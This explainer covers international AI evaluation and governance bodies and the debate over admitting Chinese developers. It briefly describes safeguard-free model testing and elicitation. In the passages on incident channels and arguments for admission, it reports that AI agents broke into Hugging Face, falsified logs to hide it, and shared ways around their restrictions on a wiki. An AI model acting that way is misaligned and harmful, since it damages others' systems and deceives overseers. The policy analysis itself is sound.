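# Developers and agencies from rival states in shared AI governance and evaluation bodies

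## What are shared AI oversight and evaluation bodies?

Shared AI oversight and evaluation bodies are institutions in which several states or companies jointly test advanced AI models, share information about their dangers, write technical standards or make oversight decisions. Most are new. Government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union launched the best-known, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in November 2024, and its *Mission Statement* (2024) is its founding text. In December 2025 it changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or the International Network for short. Companies have their own group, the Frontier Model Forum, and the international standards organisations have run a committee on AI since 2017.

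Members of a shared oversight or evaluation body give one another things that could be misused, such as a model, a set of test questions, a warning about a security hole or a vote. This is already awkward for allies and commercial competitors. It is an open question whether firms and agencies from states that treat each other as adversaries, above all China and the United States, can belong to the same body at all, and whether they can stay in it when relations worsen. A rival-state developer is a firm or laboratory that builds AI under the jurisdiction of a state that another member regards as an adversary. The label therefore depends on who applies it, and can describe a Hangzhou laboratory from Washington's perspective or a San Francisco laboratory from Beijing's.

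### How an evaluation works

An evaluation is a set of tasks used to measure what a model can do. Developers test their own models. Outside testers include private organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, and AI safety institutes, which are government-backed offices that test advanced models and study their risks. The UK has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the US has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, the US standards agency.

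Testers need access to a model, and for most leading commercial models only the developer can grant it. American developers grant it under voluntary agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued on renegotiated terms. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

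Developers frequently supply these models with the safeguards reduced or removed. A refusal shows the tester that a safeguard works, but not what the model could do without it. UK AISI therefore wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that testers need a "helpful-only" version of the model, a way to turn off any remaining safeguards, and permission to fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples).

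Access also varies in depth. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort it into three levels. With black-box access, the tester types in questions and reads the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some information about the model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. White-box access gives the tester everything, including the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. Deeper access makes testers less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but outside testers often get only shallow access, and only for days. UK AISI and Apollo Research had access to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week in 2025.

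A test starts from a specific route to harm, such as a criminal with little skill using the model to break into a company's network. The tester writes the prompts that such a person would write and picks tasks that match the steps of the attack. Automated questioning, in which a second model grades the answers against a marking scheme written by experts, takes the fewest resources. For hacking, UK AISI often uses "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model uses software tools to find an item hidden in a target computer. Human experts may also probe the model by hand. In an uplift study, people attempt a task with the model's help or with ordinary tools such as internet search, so that the tester can see how much difference the model makes. UK AISI planned these methods in tiers, from a few days of automated tests to several weeks of expert work for models that show a worrying jump in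 capability.

Much of the skill in testing a model lies in elicitation, which means using techniques such as rewording the instructions or adding tools to get the model's strongest performance. Poor elicitation makes a capable model look harmless. Because too much tuning on the same questions inflates the score, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* suggests, as a rule of thumb, tuning on 70 to 80 per cent of the questions and reporting results only on the rest. Members of a shared body have good reason to ask for each other's methods as well as their results, because a low score means little to anyone who cannot check how hard the tester tried.

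UK AISI aims to report to the developer before release. Others see the findings later, and who they are varies by country. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, the institute's findings inform its dealings with groups including companies, national security partners and international counterparts. In the United States, evaluators from across the government may join CAISI's tests and give feedback through an interagency group, the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

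The developer does not see everything either. Testers ask it to keep no logs, because it could train its next model on any test questions it recorded. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), Anthropic gave outside testers a connection that stored none of their content, and the testers sent back summaries of their initial findings. Such limits on sharing are normal even between a company and a friendly government.

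### Open-weight and closed models

Testers depend on the developer when a model is closed. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) calls a model closed if outsiders can reach it only through controlled interfaces, such as a chat product, and open (or open-weight) if the developer publishes the weights for download. Anyone with enough computing power can run, alter or inspect an open-weight model, so an evaluator in one state can test a rival's model without asking the rival or sharing any institution with it. CAISI's mandate already includes searching adversaries' AI systems for backdoors and other covert behaviour (Hurel et al., 2026), and CAISI can do this with open-weight models without the developer's permission.

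This approach is limited because the tester gets the model on the same day as everyone else, which is too late to stop the release, and nobody can recall the copies. The weights also come without the training data or the developer's internal test results. Charnock and colleagues treat access to that information as separate from access to the model itself.

### Four kinds of body

The International Network is the main example of joint testing, though a modest one. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the third round, from 2025, which tested AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with about 1,500 tasks and nine languages. Britain led the work on cybersecurity, in which evaluators from Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two public sets of hacking tasks on the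 same two open models. Each then varied different settings to see whether the scores changed, and other members helped read the transcripts. The participants replaced the models' names with letters and said they were more interested in method than in results. The published list of participants includes every member of the Network except the United States. In its founding text, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes promised to share results from members' domestic tests only "as appropriate".

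A body that exchanges safety information does not need a common test. In March 2025 the six member firms of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement to tell each other about flaws in models or their safeguards, threats such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use this information only for listed safety and security purposes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes this exchange from incident reporting, in which a firm notifies an authority, usually because the law requires it, after an event that meets a set definition. The Forum warns against mixing the two because firms will share less in a voluntary exchange if what they disclose can trigger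 a legal duty.

Standard-setting bodies write definitions and procedures that others apply. The central one for AI is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It does not test models, and its standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. The International Network has moved some way towards this kind of work. In July, UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) introduced the Network's guidance on automated evaluation, which gives outside testers common procedures, though the Network does not call them a standard.

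Binding oversight is the power to impose duties on developers and enforce them. The European Union's AI Act is the clearest case of states exercising this power together. Under the Act, providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk must evaluate the models for dangerous capabilities, test them against deliberate attack and assess the wider risks. Signatories of the accompanying Code of Practice also commit to giving independent evaluators adequate access.

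One office can belong to two of these categories. The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the Act, was also one of the three Network members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). A developer that submits its model to a joint test may therefore be giving its regulator access to it, and will want to know beforehand who the findings can be shared with.

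### Degrees of participation

Signing a declaration is the least demanding form of participation. The 2023 Bletchley Declaration acknowledged that evaluations should be a key part of AI governance. A signatory gains public standing and some say over the wording, and risks little more than its reputation if it later fails to honor the declaration.

Observers receive more. ISO has "correspondent members", which follow the development of standards but lack the full participation and voting rights of full members. The distinction is less clear in the technical committees. USNC (2012), the American national committee of the IEC, summarised rules under which an observer could comment on papers, attend meetings and even vote on late drafts. Observers reveal their interests through their comments, and the other members reveal whatever they put in the papers or say in meetings.

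A developer that supplies a model for testing gets an independent check on its work and some credibility with governments and customers. In return, it reveals the model's weaknesses and, if testers have extensive access, details of its design.

When a participant can see the test methods, the exposure shifts to whoever wrote the tests. The participant learns to measure dangerous capabilities properly, but it could also use the questions to prepare its own model to pass. For this reason the Canadian institute, as summarised by UK AISI, argues for maximum transparency about an evaluation's purpose and method, while withholding both test data on weapons and cyberattacks and the most useful tricks for defeating safeguards.

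Seconding staff, or lending employees to the body, shares knowledge that isn't written down, such as how colleagues interpret a doubtful result, which tests they trust and what worries them. It exposes the host's files and habits to the sender's employee, and what that employee knows to the host. Strict internal controls on information reduce the risk. UK AISI kept named lists of which of its own staff could see what, and gave a code name to each main company and each test before release.

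A vote gives a participant power over the outcome. In ISO and IEC committees, participating members must vote on every question formally put to them. A voter puts its position on record and may have to accept a decision it opposed. Where the rules require broad agreement, the other members depend on its consent.

Holding office is the fullest form of participation, because the chair steers the discussion and the secretariat handles the documents and the timetable. ANSI, the American standards body, provides the secretariat of the AI committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, and ISO lists Wael Diab as the committee's chair until the end of 2027. An early membership list includes the Chinese, Russian and American standards bodies as voting members, so members on one side of a rivalry have worked under officers from the other. All members can scrutinize the officeholders' conduct, and they entrust them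 with whatever passes through the office.

The order is a rough guide, because a country can vote on AI standards for years without supplying a model to anyone, and a company can get no vote even after handing over its most sensitive model.

### States, agencies and firms

It also matters who the participants are. A state can bind itself by treaty, whereas the members of the International Network are institutes and government offices. They describe themselves as technical organisations, but an agency works under instructions that its government can change. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists the aims of American participation as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering "authoritarian influence", and adds that CAISI will continue to advocate for US interests. Officials in Beijing could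 fairly read this as a declaration of rivalry. A Chinese agency in a shared body would likewise bring its own government's aims.

A private firm answers to its owners but is also subject to the law of the state where it operates. Some bodies admit firms directly. The Frontier Model Forum is made up of firms, and NIST runs a consortium that brought together more than 280 organisations, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI as well as state and local governments, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026). ISO admits one national standards organisation per country and no companies, so a firm's engineers can take part only through their country's delegation. Excluding a government may therefore still leave its companies able to join, and engineers from an excluded company may still take part as national delegates.

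### Capture, obstruction and deception

A member's hostility can take three forms inside a body:

- Capture: one member gains direction of the body's leadership, staff, data or decisions and turns them against the interests of other members.
- Obstruction: a member uses votes, procedure or the refusal to cooperate to keep the body from acting.
- Deception: a member appears to cooperate while it supplies false evidence or uses its access for a hidden purpose such as spying.

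Successful capture leaves a body under hostile control. Obstruction by several rivals leads to contested control, in which each rival can block the body but none can run it. Capture usually requires an office or a reliable majority, while obstruction requires a vote or control of something the body needs to function. Deception requires much less, because a developer can submit a doctored model for testing and a seconded employee can copy the test questions.

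## Which of these bodies include developers or agencies from rival states?

As of late November 2026, neither of the two bodies that handle the most sensitive material, the International Network and the Frontier Model Forum, has members from both China and the United States. Both countries take part in bodies that deal with draft standards, reviews of published science or voluntary pledges, and they have held a bilateral dialogue on AI since September. The United States, for its part, has stayed out of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China founded in Shanghai this year. It also opposes a governing role for the UN in AI, which China supports.

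| Body | Function | Chinese participation | US participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Network | Joint tests and common methods for government evaluators | None, though individual experts attended some meetings in 2024 | Member |
| Frontier Model Forum | Safety research and exchange of warnings between firms | None | All known members are American firms |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Voluntary safety pledges by companies | Zhipu AI signed | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others signed |
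| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | Technical standards for AI | Voting member | Voting member, and provides the secretariat |
| WAICO | Cooperation on AI between governments | Founder and host | None |
| International AI Safety Report | Review of the scientific evidence on AI risks | Government nominee on the advisory panel | Nominee for the first edition, no backing for the second |
| UN scientific panel | Review of evidence for UN member states | Two experts in a personal capacity | Two experts in a personal capacity, though the government voted against the appointments |
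| UN Global Dialogue | Discussion open to all UN member states | Entitled to attend, and favours a central UN role | Entitled to attend, but rejects UN governance of AI |
| US–China AI dialogue | Talks on risks, with a planned channel for incidents | Vice Premier He Lifeng leads | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads |

### The International Network and its Chinese counterpart

The International Network started with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* gave the same list in December 2025, when Britain became the Network's coordinator. China has never been a formal member, but some Chinese experts from institutions that do similar work attended part of the founding meeting in San Francisco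 in November 2024, according to *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025), an analysis by DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy.

China had taken part in the talks that led to the Network. A vice minister of science and technology led its delegation to the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, where China signed a declaration supporting an "internationally inclusive" network of research on the safety of advanced AI. Chinese representatives also attended the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but China did not join the governments that promised there to build a network of safety institutes. DigiChina reported three explanations for this that observers offered in private, and did not choose between them. Chinese bureaucracy may have been slow to create an institute, the organisers may have wanted only "like-minded" partners, or Chinese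 officials may have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited.

In 2024 China had no institute that could join the Network, which would have been an obstacle even if all sides had wanted it to join. China has had a counterpart to the members' institutes since February 2025, but the Network's member list had not changed ten months later. Absence from the list doesn't prove that the members have barred a country, because India also has a safety institute and is not on it.

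The Chinese counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which held its launch event alongside the AI summit in Paris. It is a coalition of existing institutions rather than a new agency. Its eight founding members are Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, and two research centres under China's industry ministry, known as CAICT and CCID. The Shanghai AI Laboratory builds its own models, but commercial developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are not founding members.

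In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025), Singer, Elmgren and Guest drew on dozens of interviews to conclude that CnAISDA's main job is to represent China in international conversations about AI, including those with other safety institutes, and that it also advises the government. As of June 2025 it did not test models itself and showed few signs of preparing to. Three of its members do run evaluations: CAICT, the Shanghai laboratory and the Beijing Academy. Chinese evaluators test for outputs that the government thinks would damage the national image, and for dangers that foreign institutes also test for, such as advice on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues found the quality of this work hard to judge from outside.

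If the Network invited China to a joint test, the testers would probably come from one of these institutes, and CnAISDA would handle the diplomacy. CnAISDA would have no obvious power to make a Chinese company hand over an unreleased model. CAISI relies on voluntary agreements too, but it already has such agreements and has used them.

CnAISDA's relationship with its own government is also unclear. Its leaders say they have official support, and Singer and colleagues find this credible but could not establish the exact relationship. A foreign agency therefore could not be sure whether CnAISDA's promise of confidentiality would bind the ministries behind it. CCID adds to this concern because it provides testing services to the military industry as well as doing civilian research. An American official would want to know which of the eight members would see any shared material. A Chinese official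 could ask the same about CAISI's partners elsewhere in the US government.

The association involves some influential people, including Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Singer and colleagues think that many of these experts are genuinely worried about catastrophic risks, while the government supports the association mainly because it wants a part in global discussions. They also see its creation as a change, because Beijing has traditionally preferred to discuss such matters at the UN.

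### Company groups and pledges

No Chinese company belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. Its website lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which founded the Forum in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, and all six companies are American. The founders' published conditions for joining concerned a firm's models and its commitment to safety, not its nationality.

The Forum's work has since made a Chinese application harder to imagine. From April 2026, according to press reports, members used it to share information about Chinese firms copying their models through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. A Chinese firm that joined today would be entering a group that shares information about alleged copying by Chinese firms, possibly including itself. On 8 September three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six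 Chinese firms, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of this kind and said that the Chinese government was probably aware of them. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that China called the accusation "groundless".

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024, are the clearest case of Chinese and American developers accepting the same terms. Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer, signed alongside Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Signatories promised to assess the severe risks of their models, to publish the thresholds at which those risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them.

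Each company applies the commitments by writing and following its own safety policy. It does not have to share models, tests or warnings with other signatories, so signing gave Zhipu no access to its American competitors' work. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may not receive controlled technology without a licence. Zhipu had no membership to lose, because the commitments had not created an organisation.

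### WAICO

China also founded and hosts an organisation of its own, WAICO. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025 at the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai, and 29 states signed the founding agreement in July 2026. Asia Times (2026) described the outcome of that month's conference as AI partnerships between China and 28 nations, mainly from the Global South. No member of the G7 group of large industrial democracies signed. Every G7 country takes part in the International Network, though Germany and Italy do so through the European Union.

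WAICO is based in Shanghai, and its founding agreement gives it a council and a secretariat. This makes it more formal than the International Network, which has no treaty, and better able to survive a policy change in one ministry. Signing usually does not bind a state by itself, because most states must also ratify such an agreement. Since WAICO is a body of states, an American developer has no obvious way to take part if its government stays out.

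Chinese state media and commentators have linked WAICO to the talks with Washington. According to Asia Times, they say the Trump administration sought a summit on AI because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand after the Shanghai conference. It is doubtful that this explains the dialogue itself, because the two presidents had already agreed in May to hold one, two months before the signing. The conference may still have made the subject more urgent for American officials.

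### Scientific reviews and the United Nations

Experts from rival states can work together more easily on a scientific review, because most of the material is already public. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the evidence on AI risks. Its advisory panel has nominees from about 30 countries. China and the United States had nominees on the panel for the first full edition, in January 2025. China remained on the panel for the second edition, in February 2026, but the US government declined to back that edition. American researchers still contributed to the text.

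The UN General Assembly created two further bodies in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, which it passed without a vote. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who summarise research for governments. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for all UN member states, and the resolution scheduled its first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body tests models or supervises developers.

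American opposition became explicit in February 2026, when the Assembly approved the panel's experts by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The panel still has two American and two Chinese members, the most the resolution allows from any one country. They serve in a personal capacity, so in principle they do not take instructions from their governments, and the American vote did not remove the Americans. By contrast, when a government withdraws from the International Network, its evaluators leave too.

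The two governments also disagree about the UN's role in AI governance. In late September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun repeated that Beijing wants that role to be central, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. After November's Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that President Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Washington has been more willing to talk to Beijing directly.

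### The US–China dialogue, from Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials first met specifically to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, as Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed the previous November. The Americans raised misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology sector. The meeting produced no joint statement, and the Biden administration held no second round. When the two presidents met in November 2024, they agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting.

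The subject returned to the presidents' agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, quoted the foreign ministry confirming that the two leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI. The governments had not yet settled on a format, and according to Lim and Kok, they did not formalise the idea at the time.

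They did so in September, less than two weeks after the American accusations about distillation. On 20 September Bessent met He Lifeng, the vice premier who leads China's trade talks, in New York. Bessent told reporters that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. He did not explain how it would work. Xi's state visit to Washington followed a few days later, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments had confirmed the plan for an incident channel.

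The two countries described the arrangement slightly differently. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the leaders had agreed to use that term instead of artificial intelligence, according to Arab News' *US, China to set up ‘communication channel’ for AI incidents*. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) called it a dialogue on artificial intelligence. But both versions included an exchange of views on risks and benefits, a further round in November and a channel for incidents.

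The dialogue is part of the two countries' trade consultations. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, which relayed a statement from China's commerce ministry, He and Bessent lead it because they already lead the economic talks, and they held the first session during that September round. The technical institutes do not run it. Having He and Bessent lead the dialogue gives AI the attention of very senior officials, but it may expose the dialogue to quarrels over tariffs and chips. The current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

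### What the incident channel would need

A channel is of little use until each government knows what to report. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA, the US-funded broadcaster, that both countries would first need domestic systems requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on when to tell each other about an incident, and would probably need technical staff, who could work in the existing safety institutes. That would give CAISI and a Chinese counterpart a reason to talk regularly without either joining the other's network.

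One likely trigger, according to Triolo, is an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computer systems in either country. This had already happened between private organisations in July, when nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and thinks both leaders should be told quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

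Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that such a channel needs no strategic trust, only a recognition that both sides are vulnerable. Named contacts, a common way of classifying incidents and emergency procedures could help each government establish the facts and avoid misreading the other's intentions. But direct lines between the two countries have not always worked. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. An AI channel could fail in the same way if officials on one side do not answer, even if the procedures are good.

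Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore pointed out that the plan also leaves out companies. This could matter a great deal, because a developer will often learn of an incident before its government does. Triolo added that the channel's survival would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. A useful warning may have to describe a flaw in a model or a victim's network, and the recipient could exploit either.

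### The November meetings

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent went further than the September announcements. He said the United States expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" with China, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). No other public statement on the dialogue comes as close to joint evaluation, but such an exchange still falls well short of a joint test because officials can compare methods without sharing a model, test questions or results. This was also one government's expectation, and Bessent warned in the same speech that the two sides should have "no illusions" about their differences.

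Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Trump and Xi then met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a person involved. In the same remarks, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

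The evidence for this agreement is thinner than for the nuclear understanding of 2024. According to VOA, neither government put it in a written statement after the talks. Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. That is compatible with Bessent's description but doesn't mention military operations. Neither government can easily hold the other to the agreement until both publish the same wording.

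The dialogue was due to resume after the summit. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news group UDN, reported on 21 November that both sides had confirmed a second session for 27 November, again within the trade consultations. The two teams had been discussing the agenda, the topics and who would attend. Who attends matters for the exchange Bessent proposed, because trade officials can announce a comparison of testing methods but would need evaluators to carry it out.

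## What are the arguments for and against admitting Chinese developers?

People who want China included argue that the dangers of AI cross borders and that a body without Chinese members covers only part of the industry. Opponents expect China to learn more than it shares, gain prestige without keeping its promises, and weaken whatever the body concludes. Most of this debate is about whether Western governments should invite Chinese officials, or talk to them at all. The same arguments apply to developers, but the stakes are higher because a developer that joins a testing body usually has to submit a model, see other people's tests, or both, while an official can attend talks without revealing anything.

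British politicians argued publicly over this in 2023, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak invited China to the Bletchley Park summit. Asian Lite (2023) quoted him saying there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without trying to engage all the leading powers. His predecessor, Liz Truss, asked him to withdraw the invitation and wrote that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at the summit, according to HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit*. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, said that engagement "only makes us look weak", but The Independent reported that some China hawks welcomed the invitation.

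Sunak chose a compromise. In the *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he announced that every country would nominate experts to a scientific review, while "like-minded governments" and AI companies had reached their own agreement on testing new models. This division has barely changed since. China has a nominee on the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report but is not a member of the International Network.

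### The arguments for admission

One argument for admitting Chinese developers is that AI failures can cross national borders. *Safer together*, on the OECD's AI policy site, gives the example of a security breach in a system that many countries use. Khalid (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances*, adds that some of this year's most alarming incidents began in an American laboratory. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents posted about 18,000 messages on a disused German wiki, where they shared ways around their restrictions. No Chinese model, laboratory or engineer was involved in either incident.

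This is good evidence that the danger does not depend on a developer's nationality, but it doesn't show that a shared body would have prevented the incidents. The argument for admission is strongest for closed models, because a government can already test a foreign open-weight model without anyone's permission.

A standard also does less good if major developers ignore it, and Chinese models are now strong enough for this to matter. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cited an October estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence that the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals by about 3 per cent on benchmarks, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. Benchmarks measure only part of what a model can do, but a testing regime that left out models this close to the lead would have a large gap.

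Chinese developers can adopt a foreign standard without joining the body that wrote it, and some have begun to. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, 17 Chinese companies signed domestic commitments in December 2024 that closely followed the Seoul ones, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory used UK AISI's testing software, Inspect. But none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them when the article appeared in 2025, and compliance elsewhere was patchy too. In a count by the research group Concordia AI, cited in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026), only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety results alongside any release in the past year. Membership might put pressure on the other five to report theirs, but nobody has tried it.

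Some former American officials want contact with China because it would show them what China is doing. Jeannette Chu, who worked on export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said that talks give the United States "visibility into where China is going", including its successes and failures. In the same remarks, reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), she asked whether Washington wanted to cut itself off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Chinese officials could see that as a reason to stay away. *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026) reported in July that Chinese technology firms had refused to meet advisers to the US Congress on a fact-finding trip. Joint testing would reveal more than a meeting would, but China would also learn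 more from it.

Exclusion may also encourage the excluded state to build its own institutions. *Can't leave China out of AI* (Li and Li, 2024) attributes China's absence from the Network to a wish to keep its distance from Western-centred rule-making. China founded WAICO less than two years later, which fits that explanation. But China's foreign ministry had already backed UN discussions on a new international AI institution in October 2023, seven months before governments announced the Network in Seoul. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by an American research institute that campaigns for international limits on AI, includes the ministry's statement. China would probably have sponsored its own institution even if the Network had invited it.

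### The arguments against admission

Collaboration on safety could strengthen a competitor, because research that makes a model safer can also make it more capable. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor's *Debatable* that an AI channel with China would probably involve theft of intellectual property, while Senator James Lankford, a Republican, supported talks. Anthropic refused to give a Chinese think tank access to its powerful Mythos model, according to a New York Times report cited by Semafor.

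How much a rival gains by joining depends on what the members share. The testing framework Inspect is already public, so a Chinese tester can use it without joining. A rival would gain more from access to unpublished test questions or a reliable way to defeat safeguards. RAND also accepts that some engagement now may be important if the United States wants to be able to cooperate with China later.

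Critics also fear that China would gain the status of membership without changing its conduct. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, cites in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* a 2015 promise by both governments not to support cyber theft for commercial advantage. It was short-lived and unenforceable, and neither side trusted the other to judge "intent". The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026) reported that top US officials also doubted whether anyone could verify or enforce an AI agreement. Kimmel points out that Washington, like Beijing, may want talks so that it can look responsible or delay binding rules.

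Some evidence suggests that China's concern is at least partly sincere. In September its spy chief published a warning that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party control, and an American official told the Los Angeles Times that this matched private thinking in Xi's government. That month TC260, the main Chinese standards body for AI, also listed deception and disobedience among the risks that models pose, according to MIRI. But MIRI was looking for encouraging statements, so its list isn't a balanced sample. A government also gives up much less by issuing a warning than by publishing a test result or allowing an inspection.

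A body that includes both countries might agree only on vague conclusions. Kimmel notes, for example, that "secure and controllable" AI can mean protecting users or protecting a country's own technology from foreign threats. A new member may also try to change who makes the decisions. The investors' blog Air Street Press cites China's attempts to move internet standards into the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency in which only states can negotiate.

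Differences over terms may be resolvable. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI since 2019 and produced three reports on terminology, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The International AI Safety Report also covers AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological misuse, even though China has a seat on its panel. Agreeing on a verdict about one company's unreleased model would be much harder.

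The best-documented objection is that China uses safety talks to contest export controls. Four people who attended the 2024 Geneva meeting told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026) that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to the controls. If Chinese members did the same in a testing body, its technical work could stall whenever Washington restricted another chip.

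Talks have not obviously weakened export controls so far. The United States tightened its chip restrictions on 16 November, and Trump and Xi still discussed military AI three days later. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* that Beijing already wants to be independent of American chips and that the controls only help it get there. If he is right, relief from the controls matters less to China than the critics assume.

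### A small group of allies or a broad membership?

A larger body is harder to run, even if none of its members are hostile. In *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson of CSIS, a Washington think tank, favoured opening the Network to more countries but warned that growth could make it slower and agreement harder to reach. They suggested admitting only countries with enough expertise to contribute. They also argued that the United States should lead the Network because it would shape practices that mostly affect American companies.

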